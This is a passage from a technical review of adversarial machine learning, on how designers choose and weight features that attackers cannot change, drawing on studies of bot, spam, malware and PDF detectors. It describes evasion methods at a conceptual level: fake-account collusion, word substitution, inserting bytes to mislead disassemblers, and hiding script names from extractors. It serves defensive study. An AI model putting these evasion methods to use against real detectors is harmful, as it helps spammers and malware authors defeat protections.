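(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

The attacker cannot change s for a real friend, but can add or drop friends, or create new accounts to serve as friends. If 30 of an account's 50 friends belong to the attacker, the attacker supplies 60% of the values in the average.

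The remaining protection depends on how the classifier summarises the neighbours' values. One colluding account is enough to raise a maximum or lower a minimum. An attacker needs slightly more than a quarter of the neighbours to collude to raise the 75th percentile to any chosen level, and about three quarters to lower it to any chosen level. A designer who knows which direction makes an account look harmless can choose summaries that take many colluders to move in that direction.

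Xu and colleagues respond to this objection in their discussion of attacks. They argue that a group of fakes with no links to the rest of the network would look suspicious. If the group has such links, its features also include data from real accounts, because DEC uses data from accounts two steps away. The attacker also does not know how a similar group of real friends would behave, so the fakes' coordinated activity should stand out.

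An attacker who befriends many real people also accumulates unaccepted friend requests, which other detectors can count. At the 32.4% acceptance rate in the Facebook sample, gaining 50 real friends would take about 154 requests, of which about 104 would go unaccepted.

This makes evasion harder, but an attacker can still manipulate the features. The attacker only needs to control enough neighbours to bring the score below the threshold. The attacker can also seek out real users who readily accept strangers, so the real neighbours are not a random sample of users. Xu and colleagues argue that a convincing group would be hard to build, but they did not measure how many colluding accounts or real friends it would take.

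Relying on neighbours can also harm real users, because DEC may misclassify someone who accepts requests from many fakes. Xu and colleagues consider this unlikely, since one link to a fake is not enough and DEC ignores requests that the user has not accepted. Flagged users can also ask for a human review.

### Simulated attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent simulations test the objection on graph neural networks, which combine an account's features with those of its neighbours. In *RoBCtrl*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let simulated bots add links to TwiBot-20, a public Twitter dataset. The attackers did not know how the detectors worked, and they added only 4% as many links as the dataset already contained.

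One detector's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 54.1%. Calling every account a bot would have been about as accurate, since about 56% of the labelled accounts in the dataset are bots. Another detector's accuracy barely changed, from 85.4% to 84.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its use of a sample of each account's neighbours, which left out many of the added links.

Sampling was much less effective on a smaller dataset with few links, where the attackers added 15% more links and the same type of detector fell from 95.1% to 56.6%. DEC also samples neighbours, so it may have the same weakness. A random sample contains, on average, the same share of colluding accounts as the full list, so it offers little protection once the attacker supplies most of the neighbours.

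A dense network does not reliably protect the detectors either. On a dataset with about 170 links per account, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in one set of runs, but by 3 to 32 in another. All these figures count real people wrongly flagged as well as bots missed, so they do not directly measure evasion.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, tested collusion more directly. They simulated 1,000 bots run by language models, had the bots build a network among themselves, and mixed them with 1,000 real accounts. Three graph-based detectors classified 69–74% of the accounts correctly. When the researchers removed the two components that shaped the bots' links and interactions, accuracy rose to 86–88%.

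That comparison is more informative than the 69–74% alone, because the detectors were trained on a different dataset and might have performed poorly on any new one. It also weakens the argument that attackers do not know how a group of real users behaves. Accounts in the bots' network were 4.77 links apart on average, almost the same as the 4.7 an earlier study found on Facebook.

The detectors still did better than chance, and Bu and colleagues did not retrain them on the new bots, which a platform would do. Both simulations also added links without needing any real person to agree to them, so neither tested the obstacle that the original argument depends on. A platform could test this obstacle by running its own fake accounts under ethical review and counting how many requests, real friends and colluding accounts each one needs before its score drops below the threshold.

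## Finding correlated features and substitutes

A designer can correctly sort features into fixed and manipulable and still build a classifier that is easy to evade. Training may split the weight between a fixed feature and a manipulable one that provides the same information. The attacker may achieve the goal in a way that does not involve the fixed feature. Or changing one feature may also change another that the designer had listed as fixed. These problems are worth treating separately because a remedy for one can make another worse.

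### A signal shared by two features

Suppose the label z is 1 for malicious items and −1 for harmless ones, and the two are equally common. The classifier receives two features, a and b, each equal to z plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The attacker cannot change a but can change b freely.

Least squares, a standard way to fit a linear model, picks the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the score and z. Here a² and b² average 2, while ab, az and bz average 1, so the best weights satisfy

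2wₐ + w_b = 1 and wₐ + 2w_b = 1.

Both weights are therefore 1/3. They are equal because the two features are interchangeable in the training data. The classifier flags an item when (a + b)/3 is above 0.

For a malicious item, a + b has mean 2 and variance 2. The classifier flags it with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 92%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t. Using a alone, the classifier flags it with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

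| Attacker's change to b | Detection with a and b | Detection with a alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| −1 | 76% | 84% |
| −2 | 50% | 84% |
| −3 | 24% | 84% |

Anyone who looked only at unaltered data would keep b, because it raises detection by eight percentage points and cuts false alarms from 16% to 8%. Whether keeping b is a mistake depends on how many attackers change it. If each attacker either lowers b by 2 or leaves it alone, the classifier with both features catches more malicious items than the one without b as long as fewer than about 19% of malicious items are altered.

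The classifier relies more on the manipulable feature when that feature is the less noisy one. If the noise in b has variance 1/4, the weights become 1/6 for a and 2/3 for b. Detection without an attack rises to 99%, but lowering b by only 1.25 now cuts it to 50%. Adding manipulable features also reduces a's share of the weight. With nine features like the original b, a supplies only a tenth of the total. Attribution methods can divide credit misleadingly between correlated features, so they do not always reveal the problem.

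### One strong feature and many weak ones

The manipulable signal can be spread across many weak features. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a model with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak feature averages η for malicious items and −η for harmless ones, with a variance of 1. Since η is small, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all d has the right sign more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. With 900 weak features, an η of 0.1 is enough.

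To get above 95% accuracy, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can reverse the weak features, so that a malicious item averages −η on each. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier that is at least 1 − δ accurate on unaltered inputs is at most δ × p/(1 − p) accurate under this attack. If p is 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data does not raise this limit. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, as long as the attacker's shifts are too small to reverse that feature.

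Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, used a version in which the strong feature x₁ is the label plus noise, and the noise in every feature has variance σ². The most accurate classifier on unaltered data takes the sign of

x₁ + η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}).

This score averages 1 + dη² for a malicious item. After the attacker lowers every feature by 2η, the average is 1 − 2η − dη². When d is at least 1/η², this average is negative and the classifier catches fewer than half of the malicious items.

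With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, it takes 100 weak features to reach this point. Together they carry exactly as much information as b did in the two-feature example, and detection without an attack is again 92%. Lowering b by 2 corresponds to lowering each of the 100 features by 0.2. This reduces detection to 50% if the attacker cannot change the strong feature, and to 44% if the attacker can lower it by 0.2 as well.

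Ordinary training can produce a classifier that uses the weak features even when they barely improve accuracy. If σ is 0.25 and there are 300 weak features, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is more than 99% accurate, with or without the attack. The classifier that is most accurate on unaltered data does only slightly better than this without the attack, and its accuracy falls below 1% under the attack.

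Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature "robust", meaning that small changes cannot reverse it. This is different from being non-manipulable. A spammer who deletes a word completely changes a yes-or-no feature, however well that word predicts spam. A feature that predicts the label only weakly may also be impossible for the attacker to change. For fixed features, the result therefore shows only that many manipulable features can outweigh a fixed one, even if each looks unimportant.

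One response is to keep only a few strong features. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits only on features that correlated relatively well with the label. This made the classifier robust without any special training method. Adding more features raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. However, research on spam filters has found that removing features can help the attacker.

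### Reaching the goal through another feature

A spammer who cannot get the word "money" past a filter can write "cash". Even if the filter relies entirely on "money", as its designer intended, the altered message no longer contains that word. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, give a similar example from intrusion detection. On a Unix system, an attacker can copy a file with either "cp" or "cat", so a detector that learns to look for only one is easy to evade.

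Lowd and Meek's cost function overstates the price of such a swap. It counts the removal of "money" as one change and the addition of "cash" as another. For yes-or-no features, Li and Vorobeychik replaced it with

c(x′, x*) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ*|.

Here x* is the ideal input, x′ is the altered one and aᵢ is the importance of feature i. The set Fᵢ, called an equivalence class, contains feature i and its acceptable substitutes. The minimum is over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed, and the term is 0 if the attacker has changed none of them.

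Suppose "money" and "cash" are substitutes, each has an importance of 1, and the ideal message contains "money" but not "cash". Lowd and Meek's cost function gives a value of 2 for replacing "money" with "cash". The new function gives 0, because the altered message contains a substitute for "money". It still gives 1 for deleting "money" without a replacement.

Treating a substitution as free is an exaggeration, because a misspelling such as "claerance" may put readers off. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked at what point substitutions would ruin the spam. Li and Vorobeychik replied that a cap on the attacker's total cost is meant to account for this, but that nobody yet knew where to set it.

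They then tested how the number of features affects evasion:

| Data | Training items | Test items | Features tried | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | 5 to 1,000 | 1/2 |
| Ling-spam email | 1,158 | 289 | 5 to 500 | 1/6 |
| Internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | 5 to 200 | 4/5 |

For the advertisements, "malicious" means only that an item is an advertisement. Li and Vorobeychik ranked the features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes, kept the top n, and trained four kinds of classifier. A simulated attacker then looked for the evasion with the lowest cost and sent the original item if that cost exceeded its budget. In one version of the attack, a word's substitutes were words that differed from it by at most two letters.

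The number of features that minimized error tended to be higher under attack than without one, probably because a short feature list omits more of the substitutes a spammer could use. If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", a filter that includes only "money" loses the whole signal, while a filter that includes both words may lose little.

The evidence for this shift is uneven. The same NeurIPS reviewer could not see it in most of the Enron plots. Li and Vorobeychik answered that the error curves are often flat near the minimum, and that they had taken the smallest number of features that reached it. They added that they did not claim the effect was universal, and named a case where it was absent. The results support the modest conclusion that pruning to a few features can hurt, and that a designer should choose the number of features by testing the classifier under attack.

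### Merging the substitutes

Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is to merge each equivalence class into one feature. If the original features record whether a word is present, the merged feature records whether any word in the class is present. If they count words, the merged feature is their total count.

Besides adding the missing words, merging the features stops the spammer from gaining an advantage by choosing the substitute with the lowest weight, because every substitute now has the same effect. If the attack needs at least one member of the class and the list is complete, the merged feature is non-manipulable even though the attacker can change any individual member.

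In the tests, merging often did much better on the Enron data than two earlier methods that anticipate the attacker's response. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error there. The poor result may be because a spelling rule merges unrelated words, such as "cash" and "cast", which differ by one letter, so the filter can no longer tell them apart. Later methods learn which features to merge instead of using a fixed rule.

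Li and Vorobeychik's second remedy keeps the features separate and trains the classifier against simulated evasion. It starts with a set of possible attacks and finds the linear classifier with the lowest combined error on harmless items and on malicious items after each attacker has chosen the best available attack. It then searches for new attacks on that classifier, adds them to the set and trains again, until the search finds nothing new. They grouped the malicious items into 100 clusters and used one typical attacker for each to keep the calculation manageable.

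This method did better than merging and the earlier methods on all three datasets. It also used more features when the attacker was allowed more trial inputs, which is further evidence that a longer feature list can be justified against a stronger attacker. The protection still depends on the simulated attacker having the right substitutes.

### Few features or many

A related piece of advice is to spread the weight evenly over many features, so that the attacker has to change more of them. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, trace a measure of this, weight evenness, partly to Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. For a linear classifier with d features,

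E = 2/(d − 1) × (d − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)),

where sₖ is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that belongs to the k largest weights. E is 1 if all the weights are the same size and 0 if one feature has all the weight.

Spreading the weight across features can work well against an attacker who makes few changes. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tested this on Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes. The experiment used 10,000 yes-or-no features and capped the size of each weight during training. When the attacker knew the classifier completely, changing two features reduced the ordinary version's detection rate to 60%, while reducing the capped version's rate that far took changes to 15 features.

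The study also trained a capped version on only the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The simulated attacker could add entries to the manifest but not remove any. On unaltered apps, this version detected significantly less malware than the others. Using only features that the attacker could not remove therefore reduced detection, and the attacker could still add misleading ones.

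Fifteen changes may not be many for an attacker who can insert large pieces of code. This capped detector is the hardened one that Pierazzi and colleagues evaded with real apps. *Adversarial Patterns* (2022) reports that their attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app for both the ordinary and the capped detector.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) explains which attacks a defender should counter by spreading weight evenly across features. If the attacker can make only a fixed total amount of change, the best attack puts all of it into the feature with the largest weight, so the defender should keep the largest weight small. If the attacker can instead shift every feature by a small amount, the damage is proportional to the sum of the weights, so the defender should keep that sum small, which tends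 to leave only a few features.

Suppose one classifier gives a weight of 1 to the strong feature from before, which averages 1 for malicious items. Another gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the 100 weak features, which average 0.1 each. Both classifiers give malicious items an average score of 1, so an attack must lower that average by more than 1 to make it negative.

| Attack | Drop in score with one strong feature | Drop in score with 100 weak features |
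|---|---|---|
| Shift every feature by 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Change one feature by 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Change all manipulable features freely, with the strong one fixed | 0 | Unlimited |

Relying on a few strong features protects a classifier better against small changes to every feature, while spreading weight evenly over many features protects it better against large changes to a few. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports a similar pattern in linear classifiers, where removing most of the weights helped against small shifts to every feature but not against attacks that limited the overall distance between the original and the altered input. Neither approach is enough if the attacker can change the manipulable features freely.

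Weight evenness does not capture this last case because it does not depend on who controls each feature. In the earlier example with one fixed feature and two manipulable ones, the classifier caught the altered item with weights of 3, 1 and 1 but missed it with weights of 1, 2 and 2, even though the second set is more even (0.8 versus 0.6).

Experiments also cast doubt on evenness as a general measure of security. Demontis and colleagues found that, on both spam and malicious PDFs, the classifier trained to favour even weights lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. But on the PDFs, a classifier that balanced even and sparse weights was also more secure than an ordinary SVM, although its weights were less even. Evenness is calculated from the weights alone, so it does not reflect that the simulated attacker could add PDF keywords but not remove them. Zhang and colleagues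 trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between evenness and the average number of changes an attacker needed.

They therefore measured the number of changes directly and used it to choose features. Their method, adversarial feature selection, looks for the set θ of a given size that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ).

G is the accuracy without an attack, S is the average minimum number of changes needed to evade the classifier, and λ is the weight the designer gives to evasion. The method adds or removes one feature at a time. At each step it retrains the classifier for every candidate, attacks it, and keeps the best result, which takes a lot of computing.

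On a collection of emails with 500 candidate words, this method detected significantly more spam under attack than ordinary selection did, with no significant loss on unaltered messages. However, an attacker who knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 of them, even without knowing the weights. On PDFs, the benefit was less certain because the results varied more. The method mainly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files and that the simulated attacker could not remove. A simulated attack can therefore help select features that are hard to change, provided the simulation correctly limits what the attacker can do.

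This suggests adding features selectively. It is worth including substitutes for a feature the classifier already relies on, preferably merged into one feature. Adding many unrelated features that an attacker can change may help against an attacker with a small budget, but it gives a more capable attacker more ways to lower the score.

### Edits that change several features

Suppose that lowering b by 2 in the two-feature example also lowers a by 1. A classifier that uses only a then drops from 84% detection to 50%. Removing b from the model does not prevent this, because a was never fixed.

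Such links are common when several features measure the same thing. *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (Meng, Miller and Jha, 2018) describes attacks on classifiers that guess who wrote a compiled program. The classifiers took features from two disassemblers, which translate a program's bytes into instructions, and a decompiler, which tries to reconstruct the source code, so a single call to the function fprintf appeared as three features. Some features also contained others. For example, the instruction pair "push rax; push rbx" cannot occur unless both instructions do.

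A correlation between features in unaltered files does not by itself stop an attacker from changing them separately. In ordinary programs, the three fprintf features should always have the same value, but one of the disassemblers also read parts of the file that the computer never loads. Meng and colleagues could insert bytes there to change that tool's features alone, without affecting how the program worked. Changing only the instruction features from this tool cut the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 45%.

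Side effects can also hinder the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that they may raise the score as easily as lower it, and that the same code can have different side effects in different programs. The attacker usually has to make the edit and extract the features again to see its effect. A designer should not count on this difficulty, though, because attackers can look for edits with fewer side effects. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that changing a few specific components of an Android app causes fewer of them than transplanting larger pieces of code.

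### Searching for stand-ins

The search starts from the lists of fixed and manipulable features and looks for manipulable features that could substitute for a fixed one, either in the model or in the attack.

The quickest way to find correlated features is to calculate the correlation between every pair and group the pairs above a cut-off. Meng and colleagues used 0.9 as an example cut-off and merged the pairs above it, so that their attack changed linked features consistently. A designer can use the same calculation to look for groups that contain both fixed and manipulable features.

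Removing correlated features during routine data cleaning can weaken a defence. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, kept one feature at random from each group with a correlation above 90%. That was reasonable for comparing attacks, but in a defence it could discard the fixed feature and keep a correlated one that an attacker can manipulate.

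Meng and colleagues note that this method misses non-linear relationships. For example, a fixed feature might be high whenever a manipulable one is either very high or very low, so that the two have almost no overall correlation. A high cut-off also misses moderate correlations. In the two-feature example, the correlation between a and b is only 0.5, yet b gets half the weight. In the example with 100 weak features, each has a correlation of about 0.07 with the strong one. A cut-off low enough to include them would probably group too many features together to be useful.

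**Prediction.** The designer can instead train a model to predict each fixed feature from all the manipulable ones together. Itzhakev and colleagues used regression this way to make attacks more consistent. After changing part of a record, they predicted new values for the features that depended on it. For a defence, the designer needs to know how well the model predicts the fixed feature on data it has not seen. A flexible model can find non-linear links and combine many weak features. In the example with 100 weak features, each explains about 0.5% of the variance of the strong feature, but together they explain 25%.

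The data should include both malicious and harmless items, because a and b vary independently within each class, and a model trained on only one class would not detect a link between them. A link that remains within each class is more likely to come from something other than class, such as an arithmetic relation or a shared source, and is a reason to check for side effects.

However, a poor prediction does not prove safety. Half of the variance of a is noise that no other feature can predict, so the explained share cannot exceed 50% even if the manipulable features reveal the label perfectly. Training a classifier on the manipulable features alone is a useful extra check. If it is nearly as accurate as the full model, a classifier can be accurate while relying little on the fixed features. The approach of Itzhakev and colleagues requires knowing in advance which features depend on others,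 and they left open how to handle features that depend on each other. A designer who only wants to measure predictability can skip identifying these dependencies, but will not learn which feature influences which.

**Expert lists.** People who know the field can list substitutes, such as synonyms, common misspellings and equivalent system commands. Statistical methods are poorly suited to finding these, because an attacker who uses one substitute often doesn't need another. "Money" and "cash" may rarely appear in the same message, for example, and a substitute that nobody has used yet isn't in the data.

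Documentation can supply part of the list automatically. APIGraph (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers*) uses it to group similar functions that Android offers to apps, because newer malware often does the same thing as older malware through a different function. *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022) extended the approach to five detectors on Android and Windows, with nearly 340,000 samples, and found that the groups slowed the detectors' decline as malware changed. This result is encouraging, but it concerns change over time, and an attacker who knew the groups could look for a function outside them.

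Like lists of fixed features, these lists go out of date and miss methods nobody thought of. Lists that are too broad merge features the classifier needs to tell apart. One way to find gaps is to block every known route in a test system and ask someone to carry out the attack anyway.

When a search finds a feature that might substitute for a fixed one, the designer can edit real malicious inputs to decide how to handle it. If an edit changes the manipulable feature but not the fixed one, the designer should prevent the model from relying on the manipulable feature instead. If the edit also changes the supposedly fixed feature, that feature belongs on the manipulable list. If the attack still works after an edit replaces the fixed feature with another, the designer should combine the two into one feature.

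## Training a classifier to depend on those features

After sorting the features and looking for substitutes, the designer has to choose how to train the classifier. The simplest method is to drop every manipulable feature. A second is to keep all the features and train against simulated attacks that change everything except the fixed ones. A third is to give a feature less weight the more easily people can change it. Tong and colleagues compared the first two methods on malicious PDFs, and a team of economists tested the third on smartphone users in Kenya.

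### Keeping only the conserved features

Tong and colleagues trained a version of the PDF classifier SL2013 on only its eight conserved features, then attacked it with EvadeML. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, guided only by the classifier's score. For each file, it makes up to 20 generations of 48 variants, checks in a sandbox that they still do harm, and builds each new generation from the most promising variants of the previous one. It failed to produce an evasive version of any of the 100 malicious test files.

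On unaltered files, the same classifier performed poorly. With the threshold set to flag 4% of harmless PDFs, it missed 11% of the malicious ones. In a test set of 4,459 harmless and 5,276 malicious files, that means about 180 false alarms and 580 missed attacks. The original SL2013 had an AUC above 99.9%.

Part of the problem is that eight yes-or-no features allow at most 256 combinations, and the classifier must give the same label to every file with the same combination. A harmless form that runs a script may match a malicious file on all eight. A classifier that used only one feature, whether the file contained JavaScript, also flagged 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of malicious ones, so the other conserved features added little.

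### Retraining against simulated attacks

To use the remaining features without leaving the classifier open to evasion, Tong and colleagues retrained it in a loop:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious training file, search for altered feature values that look as harmless as possible to the current classifier.
3. Add the results to the training data, labelled "malicious", and train again.
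4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing new or reaches a set number of rounds.

If x⁰ is the list of a malicious file's original feature values, the search in step 2 looks for the x that minimises

f(x) + λ × Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰)².

Here f(x) is the suspicion score and λ is the penalty for changing features. With yes-or-no features, each changed feature adds 1 to the sum, so a change is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than λ, which was 0.005 in most of the experiments. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then repeats from several starting points.

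Holding the conserved features fixed adds one constraint:

xᵢ = xᵢ⁰ for every conserved feature i.

Without this constraint, the simulated attack can delete the script that makes a file malicious. The result may look the same as a harmless PDF, yet step 3 labels it malicious. Training on such examples pushes the classifier to flag harmless files and disregard the conserved features. With the constraint, every simulated attack keeps its conserved features, so they remain reliable for identifying malicious files while the other features become less useful. In the earlier two-feature example, if every attacker lowered b by 2, b would have the same distribution in both classes and least squares would give it no weight.

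The table shows the share of the 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive version.

| Version | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on feature-space attacks | 62% | 70% |
| The same, with conserved features held fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained on EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

The gains from holding the conserved features fixed are too large to be due to chance, although the difference between 98% and 100% means little with 100 files. Retraining on EvadeML is a demanding comparison because it prepares the classifier for the same attack used in the test. It is also slow, because each round can involve up to 38,400 variants with 40 training files, and SL2013 needed ten rounds. The feature-space search needs no working files or sandbox once the designer has identified the conserved features.

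The constraint also limited the loss of accuracy on unaltered files. The AUC was above 99.9% for SL2013 and about 99.8% for Hidost. Ordinary feature-space retraining kept the AUC above 99%, but detection fell more at very low false alarm rates, where a practical filter has to operate. This fits the explanation that training on unconstrained attacks makes the classifier flag files that look harmless.

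It is less clear which features to hold fixed. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the four conserved paths that involve JavaScript, robustness rose to 100% for SL2013 but was only 53% for Hidost, lower than with nothing fixed. They did not determine how much small changes to the list matter, so a designer should retrain with several plausible lists and test each version on real files.

Retraining is not always necessary. EvadeML evaded PDFRate in 98% of cases when the features were continuous. It never evaded the version with binary features, even though that version had not been retrained, and the AUC was still above 99.9%. But this version was more vulnerable to an attack that imitated the PDFs the classifier rated most harmless. The versions retrained on feature-space attacks withstood that attack.

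### When the extractor misses a feature

Tong and colleagues then attacked the conserved features themselves, using the coded spellings that PDFRate's feature extractor did not recognise.

| Version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features | Altered files still detected |
|---|---|
| Conserved features only | 0% |
| All features, retrained with conserved features held fixed | 98% |
| All features, retrained with nothing held fixed | 100% |

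The invariance argument guarantees that the label stays the same only if the numbers the classifier receives do too. Here the measurement could change even though the property of the file was fixed. The classifier with only four features then had no others to use, whereas the retrained versions could still use the other 131. Retraining with no features held fixed may even have helped, because some of the simulated attacks had already removed the conserved features.

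The 98% calls for some caution because the attack did not disguise the rest of the file. An attacker could hide the conserved features and also add benign-looking content, but the team did not report a test of that combination. The result shows that the other features were a useful backup, but not how well they would work if the attacker targeted them too.

SL2013 and Hidost may also miss a script in an unusual place, because they record only common paths in a PDF's tree of objects. In a test of 376 working malicious files made by inserting scripts into harmless PDFs, a substantial number evaded the versions that used only conserved features. The version of Hidost retrained on all features, with the conserved ones held fixed, was nearly 20% more robust.

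A designer can close these gaps by converting every name to a standard form before extracting features, and by adding a feature that records whether the file contains a script anywhere. Comparing the extractor's output with what a real PDF reader loads also helps, because an attacker can hide something wherever the two differ. None of these steps requires changing the classifier, and retraining cannot recover a feature that the extractor never outputs.

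Relying on the conserved features alone was therefore not enough, and it was not always the most robust choice. It was more robust than constrained retraining against EvadeML on SL2013 (100% versus 87%), but it failed completely against the attack on PDFRate's extractor and missed more of the ordinary malware.

Retraining on one realistic attack, EvadeML, was also a poor general defence. Most of the classifiers retrained this way detected none of the attacks from MalGAN, a neural network that adds features found in harmless files to evade detection. Classifiers retrained with the conserved features held fixed detected all of them. For these PDF classifiers, keeping all the features and holding the conserved ones fixed during retraining gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness across the attacks.

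### Weighting features by the cost of changing them

Anyone who drops some features and keeps others is assuming that people can change the dropped ones effortlessly and the kept ones not at all. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, object that most behaviour lies in between. Their method, which they tested in Kenya, accounts for how hard each behaviour is to change. The results below come mainly from a revised version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

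The researchers modelled the setting on lending apps that use applicants' phone behaviour to decide how much credit to offer. People try to exploit such systems. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster spent months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to predicted traits such as income or intelligence.

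The experiment's 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks they received a flat payment, and in others the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one type of behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, and discussed such methods with participants when they joined. They did this to imitate what people would eventually learn for themselves.

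The size of the response reveals the cost. Suppose a person normally does something x⁰ times a week, and changing this to x costs them ½c(x − x⁰)² in money and effort. If each extra action pays β, the person's net gain is

β(x − x⁰) − ½c(x − x⁰)².

This is largest when x − x⁰ = β/c. A behaviour that is easy to change therefore changes a lot in response to a small payment. The table shows some of the estimates and the responses they imply for a typical person.

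| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions for a payment of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 |

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

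### Why a lower weight can be better than none

These differences between people are the main source of error. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the designer could subtract 29, but some people send many more than others for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Suppose the ideal payment equals a person's normal behaviour x⁰, which has a variance of 1. The designer pays β per unit, and person i responds by raising the behaviour by kᵢβ, where kᵢ is unrelated to x⁰ and has variance v. After the designer subtracts the average effect, the mean squared error is

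(1 − β)² + vβ⁴.

The first term is the information lost by giving the feature too little weight. The second is the error from unequal manipulation. Halving the weight cuts this error to a sixteenth. The best weight, β, satisfies β + 2vβ³ = 1.

| v | Error with full weight (β = 1) | Best weight | Error with best weight | Error without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 1 |
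| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1 |

When v is 4, using the feature at full weight produces four times as much error as dropping it. But a weight of 0.42 produces less than half as much error as dropping it, so even a feature that people can easily change may be worth keeping.

Björkegren and colleagues extended this to several features at once. Their rule chooses a constant α and a list of weights β to minimise the average of

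[yᵢ − α − β·(xᵢ⁰ + Cᵢ⁻¹β)]².

Here yᵢ is the ideal payment for person i, Cᵢ is a matrix of that person's costs, and Cᵢ⁻¹β is the predicted change in their behaviour once the rule is in use. In principle, C can also represent links between behaviours, such as when someone who wants more incoming calls sends texts asking for them. The researchers set these links to zero because their estimates were too imprecise to use.

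The comparison was with LASSO, a form of the sparse regularization that missed most of the conserved PDF features. In one of the team's simulations, LASSO dropped the harder-to-change feature first because that feature predicted the outcome less well. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) also shows in theory that penalised regressions become biased when people start to manipulate features that were clean in the training data.

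### Results in Kenya

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, to people whose phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner. These were the weights in the rule for income:

| Behaviour | LASSO, cents per action | Cost-adjusted rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

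The weight on sent texts, which are easy to change, fell by 73%, while the weight on calls fell by only 13%. Some participants saw the exact rule and a calculator for their earnings, and others learned only which trait the app was trying to detect. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the payments across all the traits.

| Condition | LASSO | Cost-adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
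| Behaviour did not affect pay | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use but secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule in use and disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the rule was disclosed, the cost-adjusted version had 11% lower error than LASSO (p = 0.021). Error was 23% higher with disclosed LASSO than with secret LASSO, and 9.3% higher with the disclosed cost-adjusted version than with secret LASSO. The 2020 paper had reported this last increase as about 8%.

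This is unusually good evidence because real people had a reason to manipulate the features and the information they needed to do it. The result for income alone, $3.48 against $3.68, could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without manipulation, a rule based on it would have been only about 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same. The pooled result is more convincing because it includes traits that phone use predicts better, such as how active someone is on the phone.

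The model produced a good rule but greatly overestimated LASSO's error. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rule, and the actual error was $4.64. For the cost-adjusted rule, it predicted $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13.

Björkegren and colleagues also used the model to simulate a simpler approach, which limited LASSO to the half or quarter of behaviours that are hardest to change. This made the rules harder to manipulate but removed useful information, and the rule that adjusts for how hard each behaviour is to change did better. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with real payments, because it relies on the same model that overestimated manipulation of LASSO.

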